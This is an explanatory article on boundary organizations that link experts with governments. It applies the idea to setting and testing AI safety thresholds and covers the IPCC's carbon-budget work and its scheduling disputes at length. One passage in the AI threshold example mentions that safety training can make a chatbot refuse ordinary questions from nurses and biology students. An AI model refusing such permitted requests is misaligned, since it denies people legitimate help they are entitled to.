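# Institutions that connect technical AI experts with the public bodies that set values

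## What these institutions do and how researchers judge them

A boundary organization is an institution that works between science and politics, involves people from both sides, and is accountable to each separately. Such institutions, and others that do part of the same job, advise governments on climate change, air pollution, medicines, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). They help officials turn a public judgement, such as how much risk is acceptable, into something engineers can measure. They also tell officials what science cannot deliver.

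For AI, the public judgement is often missing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons by its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. A government tester can count how often an AI model gives dangerous advice, but can't determine from that count how often is too often.

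Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the British parliament, treats alignment with human values as part of AI safety, and adds that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The phrase "human values" is too vague for a programmer to work with, so developers need alignment requirements, which are statements of how an AI system must or must not behave, precise enough to train for or test. "Be harmless" is also too vague, while "Refuse requests for instructions for making nerve agents, in any language" comes closer, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a refusal. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most of the argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models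 at a given time.

A value-setting body is a parliament, government, court, regulator or public assembly entitled to decide what is acceptable. It may, for example, set an acceptable-risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or change.

### The line between science and politics

A visible line between science and politics helps scientists protect their reputation for following the evidence and politicians protect their claim to speak for voters. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called drawing and defending such lines "boundary work" in a 1983 article on how scientists separate science from non-science. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the line differently depending on his opponent. Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when arguing against the clergy and its theoretical purity when arguing against engineers.

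Other researchers applied the idea to government. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, took from this scholarship the view that no fixed set of methods separates science from everything else, and that people draw the line according to circumstances and strategy. They also reported that Sheila Jasanoff, who had studied the scientists advising US regulators, found that blurring the line can lead to more productive policy than the strict separation many people recommend. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* that when the line is too strict, science neither learns from practice nor contributes to it. But without any line, politicians can distort the science, and voters may come to see politicians as mouthpieces for technicians.

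Objects that experts and public bodies both use can steady the relationship between them. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer called these boundary objects in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional biologists used the same specimens and maps for different ends. *Visual brokerage*, an article on data graphics, quotes their definition of boundary objects as those that "inhabit several intersecting social worlds" and meet the information needs of each. Guston and colleagues give the example of a patent, which a scientist uses to establish who made a discovery first, or to earn money, and a politician uses to measure whether research spending is productive. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs*, which concerns the spread of genes between populations, gives risk assessments as another example. A risk threshold for an AI model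 could also be a boundary object, since an engineer would treat it as a test the model has to pass and a minister would treat it as a promise to the public.

A boundary object provides stability only while both sides agree to use it. Politicians may, for example, stop caring about patent counts. Guston proposed supporting these objects with an organization that meets three criteria. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects. It involves participants from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them. And it has separate lines of accountability to politics and science.

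The idea of double accountability comes from principal-agent theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more and whom the principal cannot fully watch. A minister who commissions a technical assessment may be unable to tell whether the assessors are competent (a problem economists call adverse selection) or whether they cut corners (moral hazard). The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals, who each need something from it. Guston and colleagues attribute its stability to being accountable to both, even though they make opposing demands, whereas other organizations protect themselves by keeping outside authorities at a distance.

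The evidence for this was thin at first. The report came out of a two-day workshop in December 1999 that examined five candidate organizations, and Guston presented it as a check on whether the idea was plausible, leaving formal testing for later. Using the satisfaction of both principals as the measure of success is also a problem, because an organization could satisfy them by avoiding every question that might upset either one. An organization's survival is some evidence that it is useful, but researchers still need a separate account of its usefulness.

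### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

David Cash and colleagues concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise the credibility, salience and legitimacy of the information at the same time. The article drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on how scientists warn officials about eruptions.

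In a companion working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) developed the three ideas from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. Unless the two talk, the scientist may answer a question the official does not face, or answer the right question too late. Salience is whether the information bears on the decision at hand and arrives in time. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official has to choose whom to believe. Credibility is whether people judge the technical evidence and arguments adequate. Most officials cannot check the evidence themselves, so they rely on proxies such as the experts' standing, the organization's record and whether interested parties seem to have steered the work. If more officials with different constituencies are involved, they will ask who chose the questions and whose concerns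 went unheard. Legitimacy is whether people see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of the values of those affected.

Scientifically sound work can fail if it lacks salience or legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was written for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored the answers. In the early years of the UN climate panel, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists took part.

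The working paper's fullest success story comes from southwest Nebraska, where farmers irrigate from the High Plains Aquifer and signs of over-pumping had been growing for 25 years. A local water district and a county extension agent, whose job links farmers with university research, organized a project to build a computer model of the groundwater. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would affect the rate of depletion. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept their own peer review, while district technicians contributed readings from local wells. The district remained responsible for regulation, and its manager answered to voters and state agencies. The extension agent answered to county committees and the university. Several water districts in Texas, by contrast, had concluded by the late 1990s that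 they needed to regulate pumping, but they had no close ties to researchers or state managers and lacked information good enough to convince their constituents that regulation was worthwhile.

A second pair of cases concerns forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, founded in 1994, connected climate modellers with the people who manage water, farming and emergencies on US-affiliated islands. It depended on funding contracts from a US federal agency and on the continued participation of local managers, who could leave if the forecasts were of no use. The managers contributed streamflow and rainfall data, which made the forecasts more specific and easier for them to believe. Southern Africa had no equivalent. An institute in New York tried to fill part of the role but struggled as an outsider,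 and local farmers got forecasts too late or did not know how to interpret them.

The contrasts offer some support for the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of having an intermediary. As Cash and colleagues acknowledge, southern African farmers may also have been less able to act on even a good forecast.

The 2003 article names three functions that successful intermediaries performed: communication, translation and mediation. Communication means regular exchange in both directions, starting when people choose the questions. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* describes it as continuing throughout the research. Translation puts technical terms into language that everyone involved can follow, so that people outside the field can see why a finding deserves belief. Mediation deals with conflict. In Nebraska, for example, the district manager and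 the extension agent brokered an agreement on where the scientists' role began and ended.

Cash and colleagues argue that information has to reach a minimum on each of these attributes, for several audiences at once, and that extra credibility cannot make up for a process that people regard as rigged. This is hard because a step that helps with one attribute can damage another.

| Step | What it can improve | What it can damage |
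|---|---|---|
| Officials help to choose the research questions | Salience | Credibility, if the science now looks political |
| Scientists work in isolation from officials | Credibility | Salience, because nobody in the room knows the decision |
| Organizers exclude sceptics and experts outside the mainstream | Credibility | Legitimacy |
| Organizers admit many more groups | Legitimacy | Salience, if the newcomers reframe the issue away from what the audience needs; credibility too |

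Sometimes, though, the same step helps on every count, as local data did in the Pacific. Timing can also help. The US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups of stakeholders, who helped set the agenda, and later moved to more selective expert analysis. But Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the balance.

### From a public value to a test and back

Communication between a value-setting body and technical AI experts passes through several steps, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a parliament decides that chatbots open to the public must not help anyone build a weapon capable of mass killing. This decision sets a value but doesn't establish how to tell whether a chatbot upholds it.

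Technical staff then turn it into a measurable alignment requirement by writing down which requests count, how much detail in an answer amounts to help, and who will grade the answers. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because a chatbot can satisfy the written requirement and still do what parliament wanted to prevent. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international research agenda for AI safety, separates the corresponding jobs of defining a system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as specified. A good assessment result is no evidence that the purpose was defined well.

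The next step is to set a threshold. No finite number of tests can establish that a system never gives harmful answers, though that would be the natural goal. Suppose parliament learns this from its advisers and settles for a rate of less than one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts.

The testers make 1,000 attempts and see no harmful answer. This is weaker evidence that the chatbot meets the limit than it seems. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* clean attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A chatbot with twice the permitted rate, 2 in 1,000, would still get through 1,000 attempts without a failure about 13.5% of the time. The testers need about 3,000 clean attempts to reduce the chance of a false pass to 5% for a chatbot exactly at the limit.

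The result then goes back to parliament with its uncertainty stated. The chatbot gave no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts, so for requests like those in the test, the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The report should include a warning that a determined attacker will look for requests unlike those tested. It may also include findings that nobody asked for, such as that the same training makes the chatbot refuse ordinary questions from nurses and biology students. Parliament can then tighten the limit, relax it, pay for more testing or reword its aim. Without the report, parliament would not learn the drawbacks of its instruction or how far anyone could fulfil it.

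In practice AI companies do much of this work alone. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, described what the companies' published safety policies have in common. The policies name capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards, and they set conditions under which a company would halt its plans to release a model. METR noted that there was no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored policies of this kind and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" where they needed measurable conditions. The companies therefore have thresholds for what a model can do but no usable statement of how much risk those thresholds should prevent.

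### How firm the framework is

Some of the doubts come from inside the research programme. Clark and colleagues warned that most of the evidence for these ideas came from single local or national cases, mostly fairly simple ones in a few countries of Europe and North America, yet people were using the conclusions to redesign research in the developing world. Their own study compared programmes on tropical forests and farming in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and Southeast Asia, and found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier studies had documented. Much of the variety depended on whether users saw the knowledge as coming from one source or from several in conflict, and on what they wanted it for. When researchers wanted only to understand something better, credibility was the central challenge. Advising one minister and supporting a negotiation among several governments each made different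 demands. Advice on how to set up a boundary organization therefore does not transfer easily from one setting to another, and AI differs even more from the Nebraska groundwater case than tropical forestry does.

Ulrich Heink and colleagues (2015) argued in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* that the three attributes are ambiguous ("relevance" is their name for salience). Cash and colleagues define all three as perceptions, which vary from one audience to another, but the summary table in Clark and colleagues includes whether the information is "true or technically adequate". That doesn't depend on what the audience believes, since people can trust an assessment that is wrong. The attributes also overlap, since people judge both credibility and legitimacy by looking at who took part. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool*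 applies the attributes to health care and describes it as a significant challenge that they can mean different things to different stakeholders.

A related worry is circularity. Cash and colleagues hold that each attribute has a minimum level, but they do not say what it is, and they allow it to vary between issues and over time. When officials ignore a report, an analyst can therefore nearly always find an attribute on which it fell short.

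Part of this criticism can be answered, because Cash and colleagues wanted to explain influence, which depends on what people believe about a source, whether or not it is true. Perception is the right thing to study for that purpose. Circularity is also less of a threat if researchers question the audiences before the decision and predict the outcome. But the attributes are still not a standard of good advice. Anyone judging an AI safety institute (a government technical body that evaluates advanced models, usually without powers to regulate them) has to ask separately whether ministers and companies trust its tests and whether the tests are any good.

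Jasanoff's idea of co-production challenges the sequence of steps, which assumes that a value comes first and a measurement follows. On her account, people produce knowledge and political order together, and each shapes the other. Jasanoff (1992) found a paradox at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Policymakers demanded "good science" because they believed it could justify costly decisions, while congressional inquiries and investigative journalism showed a deep public loss of faith in science. An agency in that position cannot rely on science to already have public authority. *Crafting Usable Knowledge for Sustainable Development* (Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes knowledge making and decision making as shaping one another.

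Something similar may be happening with AI. The companies' safety policies concentrate on predefined categories such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Officials who receive test results in those categories year after year could easily come to think they cover all the dangers. A chatbot's failure rate is still a matter of fact, but the categories can influence which failures people choose to count.

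Guston and colleagues accept the point and describe the boundary organization as the place where co-production happens. If measurements and political aims are going to shape each other anyway, it is better that they do so where both sides have standing and can object. The steps can then still serve as a rule about who is responsible for which decision, even if ideas do not arrive in that order. Guston and colleagues concede that there is little sense of when this mixing stops being productive and becomes destructive.

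### Values inside the measurements

Philosophers of science have attacked a different assumption, that experts can supply the facts and leave all the values to others. Richard Rudner made the case in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require far more evidence that a drug's toxic ingredient is below a lethal dose than that a machine is stamping belt buckles correctly. This is called the argument from inductive risk, which is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

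The 95% in the chatbot example is a judgement of this kind. At 99% confidence, the testers would need about 4,600 clean attempts, and fewer dangerous chatbots would pass, but more acceptable ones would fail. If a single harmful answer means failure, a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit that parliament set, passes the test of 3,000 attempts only about 22% of the time and the test of 4,600 about 10% of the time. A false pass endangers the public, while a false failure hurts the developer and the people who would have used the product. Statistics can be used to calculate how reducing one error increases the other, but not to decide which balance between them is right.

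Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the decision maker act on that. For the chatbot, this would mean publishing the number of attempts and failures and letting a minister choose the level of confidence, which is good but incomplete practice. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability itself means accepting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) took the argument further, using dioxin studies in which pathologists read the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Such judgements enter the data before anyone calculates a probability. A person makes a similar judgement when grading a chatbot's vague and partly useful answer as "help" or "no help".

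Douglas argued that values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not take the place of evidence. A tester who dislikes a company, for example, may not count that dislike against its model. Official doctrine in the United States is compatible with this view. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) repeated advice from ten years earlier that agencies should keep the assessment of risks conceptually distinct from the choice of what to do about them. Its wording includes both "scientific findings and policy judgments" in the assessment, and the distinction is meant to keep these apart from the political and economic considerations that enter later.

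If experts cannot avoid value judgements, the practical question is which ones they should make alone. An organization that answers to a value-setting body can refer large judgements, such as the level of confidence or the balance between false passes and false failures, back to that body and show how each choice changes the result. It cannot do this for thousands of small grading decisions that no minister will see. For those, the public depends on the graders' written instructions and on whether someone outside the organization can regrade a sample and compare the results.

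## The climate panel: from a temperature limit to a carbon budget

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988. Commentators often compare the UN's newer scientific panel on AI with it. Its members are 195 governments, but unpaid scientists write its reports. They review published research and judge how well it supports each conclusion, but do no new research for the reports.

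The panel's rules require its reports to be relevant to policy but neutral about it. An author may tell governments what a 1.5°C limit would require of them, but not whether to adopt it.

### How governments and scientists produce a report

An assessment takes five to seven years. Three working groups each write a report, one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (ways to limit emissions), and a shorter synthesis follows. Governments first agree on what each report will cover. In February 2025 they settled the chapter outlines for the current, seventh assessment, which include references to equity and justice that Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute, calls unprecedented. Governments and observer organizations then nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments picks the authors.

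Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments both review the second. The authors have to answer every comment in writing, review editors check that they do, and the panel later publishes all the comments and answers. For the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, 91 authors and review editors from 40 countries handled 42,001 comments.

Ministers or their staff usually read the summary for policymakers instead of the chapters, and governments approve that summary line by line at a meeting that lasts about a week. A sentence goes up on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors in the room say whether the new wording still fits the evidence in the chapters. The sentence passes once no government objects to it. Authors can veto wording that the chapters do not support, and a government can block a sentence however good the evidence for it. The rules let a government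 record its dissent if agreement proves impossible, but chairs push hard for consensus and send the parties into small groups to find a compromise.

Governments accept the chapters as a whole, as a balanced account of the research, rather than going through them in this way. A finding that delegates strike from the summary therefore normally stays in the underlying chapter. Authors may afterwards make substantive changes to a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary.

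### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC summarizes thousands of studies, so it uses two standard scales to express doubt uniformly. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and authors choose one by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. Likelihood is a probability, which authors give only where the evidence allows one. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. Confidence in a finding is separate from the probability it states, just as someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads.

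The vocabulary makes authors commit themselves, but readers do not always interpret the words as intended. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and said what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they had the definitions to hand. The answers matched the definitions more closely when the sentences included the numbers next to the words.

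### Turning 1.5°C into tonnes

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. This was a decision about how much harm to accept, and small island states, which stand to lose territory to the sea, had campaigned for years for the lower figure. Scientists also influenced the decision through a UN dialogue between experts and negotiators from 2013 to 2015. The organizers of the dialogue concluded that governments should stop thinking of 2°C as safe and treat it as a "defence line". In Paris, governments also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions consistent with that limit.

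An energy ministry can't work out what to do from a temperature limit alone. The climate panel could convert the limit into something more usable because warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the part not yet used is the remaining carbon budget.

An international team of scientists now updates this figure every year between IPCC reports. According to Science Media Centre's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25*, the team follows the IPCC's methods as closely as possible. Its estimate for the start of 2026 goes like this:

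- Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C before the limit.
- Changes in other pollutants will probably add 0.10°C. Methane is one of them. Another is the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight, since the planet loses their cooling effect as the air gets cleaner. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
- The central estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by 0.45°C, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes.
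- Countries had already emitted 213 billion tonnes between the middle of that decade and its end, and the team takes off another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost.

These rounded inputs leave about 136 billion tonnes, and the team's published figure is 130 billion.

The 0.45°C figure is the middle of a range. There is about a 50% chance that the planet responds more strongly to carbon dioxide, in which case emitting the full budget would push warming past the limit. To raise the chance of staying within the limit to 67%, the team has to assume a stronger response, in effect about 0.53°C, which reduces the budget to 80 billion tonnes. The table compares the IPCC's estimates of 2018 and 2021 with the latest update, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

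| Chance of staying within 1.5°C | 2018 special report, from the start of 2018 | 2021 assessment, from the start of 2020 | Latest update, from the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 840 | 650 | 210 |
| 50% | 580 | 500 | 130 |
| 67% | 420 | 400 | 80 |
| 83% | not given | 300 | 30 |

The 2018 report also gave governments a date for reaching net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they still emit. It collected computer-modelled pathways for the world economy that kept warming to 1.5°C or exceeded it only slightly and temporarily. In these pathways, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. For 2°C, the date was around 2070.

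### Who chose the odds

The Paris Agreement doesn't specify a probability of staying within its temperature limit. At the 2018 rate of about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the world could keep emitting for almost 14 years with a 50% chance of staying within the limit, or for ten years with a 67% chance. Measurement could not settle which chance countries should accept, because the choice depends on how bad it would be to exceed the limit, the cost of faster cuts, and who would bear the harm and the cost. Choosing the level of confidence for a safety test requires the same kind of judgement.

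*Global Warming of 1.5°C* handled part of this well. It gave budgets for several probabilities, which left the choice open, and governments approved a summary that contained both the 50% and the 66% figures. But the report also needed a rule for which pathways counted as meeting each limit. It required a chance of at least 66% for 2°C but only about 50% for 1.5°C, because no available pathway kept warming below 1.5°C throughout the century with a chance above 66%. Under the stricter rule, the panel would have had to tell governments that nobody had found a way to do what they had asked about. The well-known date of 2050 therefore depends on odds that experts chose partly because of which pathways the models could produce.

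Other choices looked purely technical but changed the budget just as much. The 580 billion tonnes in the 2018 report is based on air temperature near the surface everywhere. Many records of past warming use water temperature over the oceans, and on that measure the budget at 50% was 770 billion tonnes. The difference of 190 billion tonnes is larger than the difference between the 50% and 67% budgets. Both figures appear in the summary, along with an acknowledgement that improved methods had enlarged the budget by about 300 billion tonnes, or seven years of emissions, since the previous assessment.

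The table's probabilities also reflect only uncertainty about how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. They leave out, for example, uncertainty about how quickly countries will reduce methane, which could shift the latest budgets by around 200 billion tonnes in either direction. A minister would therefore be wrong to read "67%" as the overall chance of staying within the temperature limit.

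### What governments did with the answer

Some governments at first avoided endorsing the report. When the panel accepted it in October 2018, the United States said that acceptance did not imply endorsement of its findings. At the UN climate summit in Katowice that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked wording that "welcomed" the report, so the summit welcomed its "timely completion" instead. Three years later, countries in the same UN process adopted the report's central numbers in the Glasgow Climate Pact, without stating the odds: a reduction of 45% by 2030 from the 2010 level, and net zero around mid-century.

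The budget also reached national institutions. After the 2018 report, the British government asked its statutory climate advisers to reconsider the country's target, and parliament legislated for net zero by 2050 the following year. In Germany, an official advisory council divided the global budget by population to calculate the national share for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C. The Constitutional Court discussed the calculation's uncertainties but relied on it in 2021, when it ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to people living after 2030. The carbon budget is a good example of a boundary object because climate scientists use it to summarize a physical relationship, while the court used it to consider whether one generation was leaving enough for the next.

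The remaining budget that scientists report to governments has since shrunk. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) projects that the budget for an 83% chance of staying within the temperature limit will run out in 2026, and the budget for a 50% chance in 2029. The 50% budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes from one year to the next, even though the world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. The paper attributes this to a smaller rise in human-caused warming than scientists had expected, which offset most of the year's emissions. The 50% budget has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the 2021 assessment. Emissions account for roughly 250 billion of that, and revised science for the rest, mainly through a better estimate of the cooling particles. Governments will find it hard to use the budget as a fixed allowance when it changes with the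 science as well as with emissions.

Another group, the Global Carbon Project, puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The two estimates differ by more than 20 billion tonnes, because the figure of 130 billion dates from January and most of a year's emissions have followed. The announcement describes the 150 billion as the amount people can emit before warming reaches 1.5°C and attaches no probability. The project's previous edition gave 170 billion tonnes for a 50% likelihood, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). Leaving out the probability makes the sentence easier to read, but it hides the value judgement about what odds to accept from the people who are supposed to make it.

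In October 2026 UNEP told governments that going above 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Even in the lowest-warming scenario UNEP considered possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, then declines. That scenario would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, while governments' current pledges, if all kept, would cut them by 5–8% and 11–15% from 2025 levels. UNEP still describes the scenario as aligned with the Paris goal, because temperatures would return to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

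Governments also have to decide whether a limit still counts as one if the world exceeds it for decades. Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, had warned in *Climate Advisers Must Maintain Integrity* (2015) that advisers were under pressure to keep ambitious targets looking achievable, and that they did so by assuming that later generations would remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The 2018 report is open to the same objection, since every pathway with little or no overshoot relied on removing 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. The report's summary disclosed this, so governments could have known what they were relying on, but a pathway with a very optimistic assumption is still easier for them to accept than being told that the target can't be met.

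### The glacier error and the review of 2010

The panel's worst scientific embarrassment came from a passage that governments had never approved line by line. In the 2007 report on impacts, a chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a magazine's account of one glaciologist's remarks in 1999. Glaciologists considered it physically impossible for so much ice to melt so soon. During the review, the Japanese government asked what level of likelihood the authors meant, but they kept the sentence without properly answering the question.

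In January 2010 the panel expressed regret for the error. That March its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine how the panel worked. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August. It judged the process successful overall but found that review editors lacked the authority to make authors address serious comments, and that authors did not consistently follow the rules on sources outside the scientific journals. It also found that some of the impacts report's authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence or were too vague to be proved wrong.

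The panel made many of the recommended changes within two years. Under new guidance, authors were to base each level of confidence on their ratings of evidence and agreement. The panel also tightened its rules on sources and review, adopted an error-correction procedure and a conflict-of-interest policy, and created an executive committee to act between meetings. Governments were less willing to share control. Shapiro's committee had wanted outsiders on the executive committee and an elected executive director to run the secretariat, but the panel adopted neither proposal.

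The committee also criticized the approval meetings, which often end with a session that runs through the night. This gives an advantage to countries with large delegations and to delegates with stamina. Some people the committee consulted suspected that late changes were politically motivated. The committee recommended that governments send written comments before the meetings. Governments now do this, but the overnight sessions have continued.

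### Whether approval waters down the science

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings, since ministers cannot easily dismiss a sentence that their own delegation agreed to. Critics reply that a text acceptable to every government, including oil exporters, must be weaker than the science. Their best case is the approval of the mitigation summary in Berlin in April 2014. Delegates removed figures and text that showed emissions for groups of countries sorted by income. They also cut almost 75% of the text of a section on international cooperation, according to an open letter by Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the underlying chapter. Stavins blamed a conflict of interest more than bad faith. Many of the delegates also represented their countries in the treaty negotiations, and they rejected anything that another country could later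 quote against them.

Researchers who had worked on the report disagreed about the removal of the figures. In *Science* that summer, David Victor and two co-authors regretted the loss, because the figures used newer and more informative categories than the treaty's old division into developed and developing countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, replied in *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014) that no way of grouping countries is neutral. Grouping them by current income draws attention to the fast growth of emissions in countries such as China and away from the countries that emitted most in the past. On this view, the delegates were right that the figures contained a value judgement. But they could have asked for additional figures with a different grouping, and deleting the originals left policymakers with less information.

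Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with approved texts in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*. They found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer, and that much of the new text added detail or clarification. This counts against the idea that delegates mainly delete. But three of the four authors had helped to lead the working group on impacts, so they were partly assessing their own work. A count of added words also can't show whether the deleted words mattered more.

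A weak sentence in a summary may also reflect the scientists' own caution rather than a delegate's changes. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) reviewed past projections and concluded that climate scientists had tended to underestimate changes. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint, which would apply even without government review.

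The governments have accepted strong statements about the physical science. In 2021 they all approved a sentence calling it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. The approval session in Berlin damaged material that compared countries with each other or evaluated their agreements, and the evidence most plausibly suggests that approval does the most damage to this kind of material. A reader who wants to know how much the seas will rise loses little by reading only the summary, but the chapters are a better source on which countries' emissions are growing.

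The evidence for ownership is weaker, because the panel has never run without approval, so there is no comparison. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had no such procedure and failed, and the body that later took over its task adopted line-by-line approval. But the assessment's lack of salience could explain its failure just as well. Events after 2018 are mixed evidence. Four governments resisted the report within weeks of approving it, yet nearly 200 endorsed its numbers in Glasgow. Approval seems to make findings harder to dispute over time without obliging anyone to act on them.

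### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments may influence the panel most through its schedule. Under the Paris Agreement they review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second is due to conclude at a summit in late 2028. At the first stocktake, governments invited the panel to consider having its products ready for the second (Climate Analytics, 2025). When the panel first discussed the schedule in 2024, most governments supported completing the reports in time, but a few "strenuously objected". One person at the meeting told Carbon Brief (*IPCC*) that most of the resistance came from Saudi Arabia, China and India. By October 2026 governments had failed six times in a row to agree on dates. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the loudest advocates of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation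 after the stocktake.

Those who want more time have an argument that does not depend on their motives. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)*, they want governments to have longer to review the drafts. That matters most to countries with few specialists, and it is the kind of concern on which the panel's legitimacy depends. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out the objection that fitting the reports to the stocktake would compress the work and politicize the science. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025. The October meeting ended with four possible timetables:

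| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under the first option, the last report's authors would have about 37 months from their selection, compared with about 46 in the fifth assessment, which finished in 2014. Even on this faster timetable, the reports on impacts and mitigation would miss the technical phase of the stocktake, which Bomzan says ends in June 2028, though ministers would have them for the final summit. Under the third option, those two reports would arrive months after the summit, and ministers would have to review their progress using an assessment of mitigation from 2022. A Pacific island envoy called the delay a "travesty". It would seriously reduce the reports'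 salience, which would benefit any country that dislikes their likely conclusions, whatever its stated reasons.

Because the panel decides by consensus, a minority can prolong the dispute without contesting any finding. The October meeting also ended without a budget, leaving the panel in what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments resumed the talks online, agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December, and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, called the discussions encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the panel's announcement was "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions". Skea had said in April that publishing all the reports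 by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the delay to March has already secured the later date that some governments wanted.

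## Air pollution limits: a legal standard, its science advisers and an industry-funded institute

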